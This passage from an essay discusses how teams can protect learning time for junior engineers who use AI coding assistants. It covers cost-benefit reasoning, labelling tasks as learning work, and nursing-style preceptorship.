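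Skipping the hints can be a reasonable choice for a junior engineer. Suppose working through the refund code with hints takes 25 minutes longer than accepting a fix, and understanding the code saves five minutes on each later change. The junior recovers the extra time after five changes, or sooner if understanding the code prevents a serious mistake. But the deadline is today, and the junior may have moved to another team by the fifth change. The employer has more reason than the junior to care about later changes, so it makes sense for the employer to provide the extra time.

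Teams can do this by deciding in advance which work is for learning. Hints suit a small change with no deadline, especially in code the junior will see again, better than an urgent fault in the payment job. Mayr labels the parts of a programming course by whether they mainly teach students to write code, understand concepts or work methodically, so that students know where to be careful about handing work to AI. A team could label its tasks similarly, though Mayr has not measured whether the labels improve learning.

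Assigning someone to teach junior engineers may work better than reserving hours for learning. In InfoQ's *How Will We Train Developers If AI Does the Routine Work* (2026), the programmer Scott Hanselman suggests that the software industry copy preceptorship from nursing, where an experienced nurse supervises a new one on the job. A preceptor whose job includes teaching has less reason to tell a junior to ask the AI. InfoQ's *How to Develop Software Engineering Skills in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that building skill requires slowing down and that senior developers can coach juniors in how to learn.

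Huang and Vishnoi's model supports settling such rules in advance, and a rule also means the junior doesn't have to justify slow work every time. The rule will last only if managers accept that protected tasks take longer, because juniors who are still judged by the number of changes they finish will go back to the faster mode.
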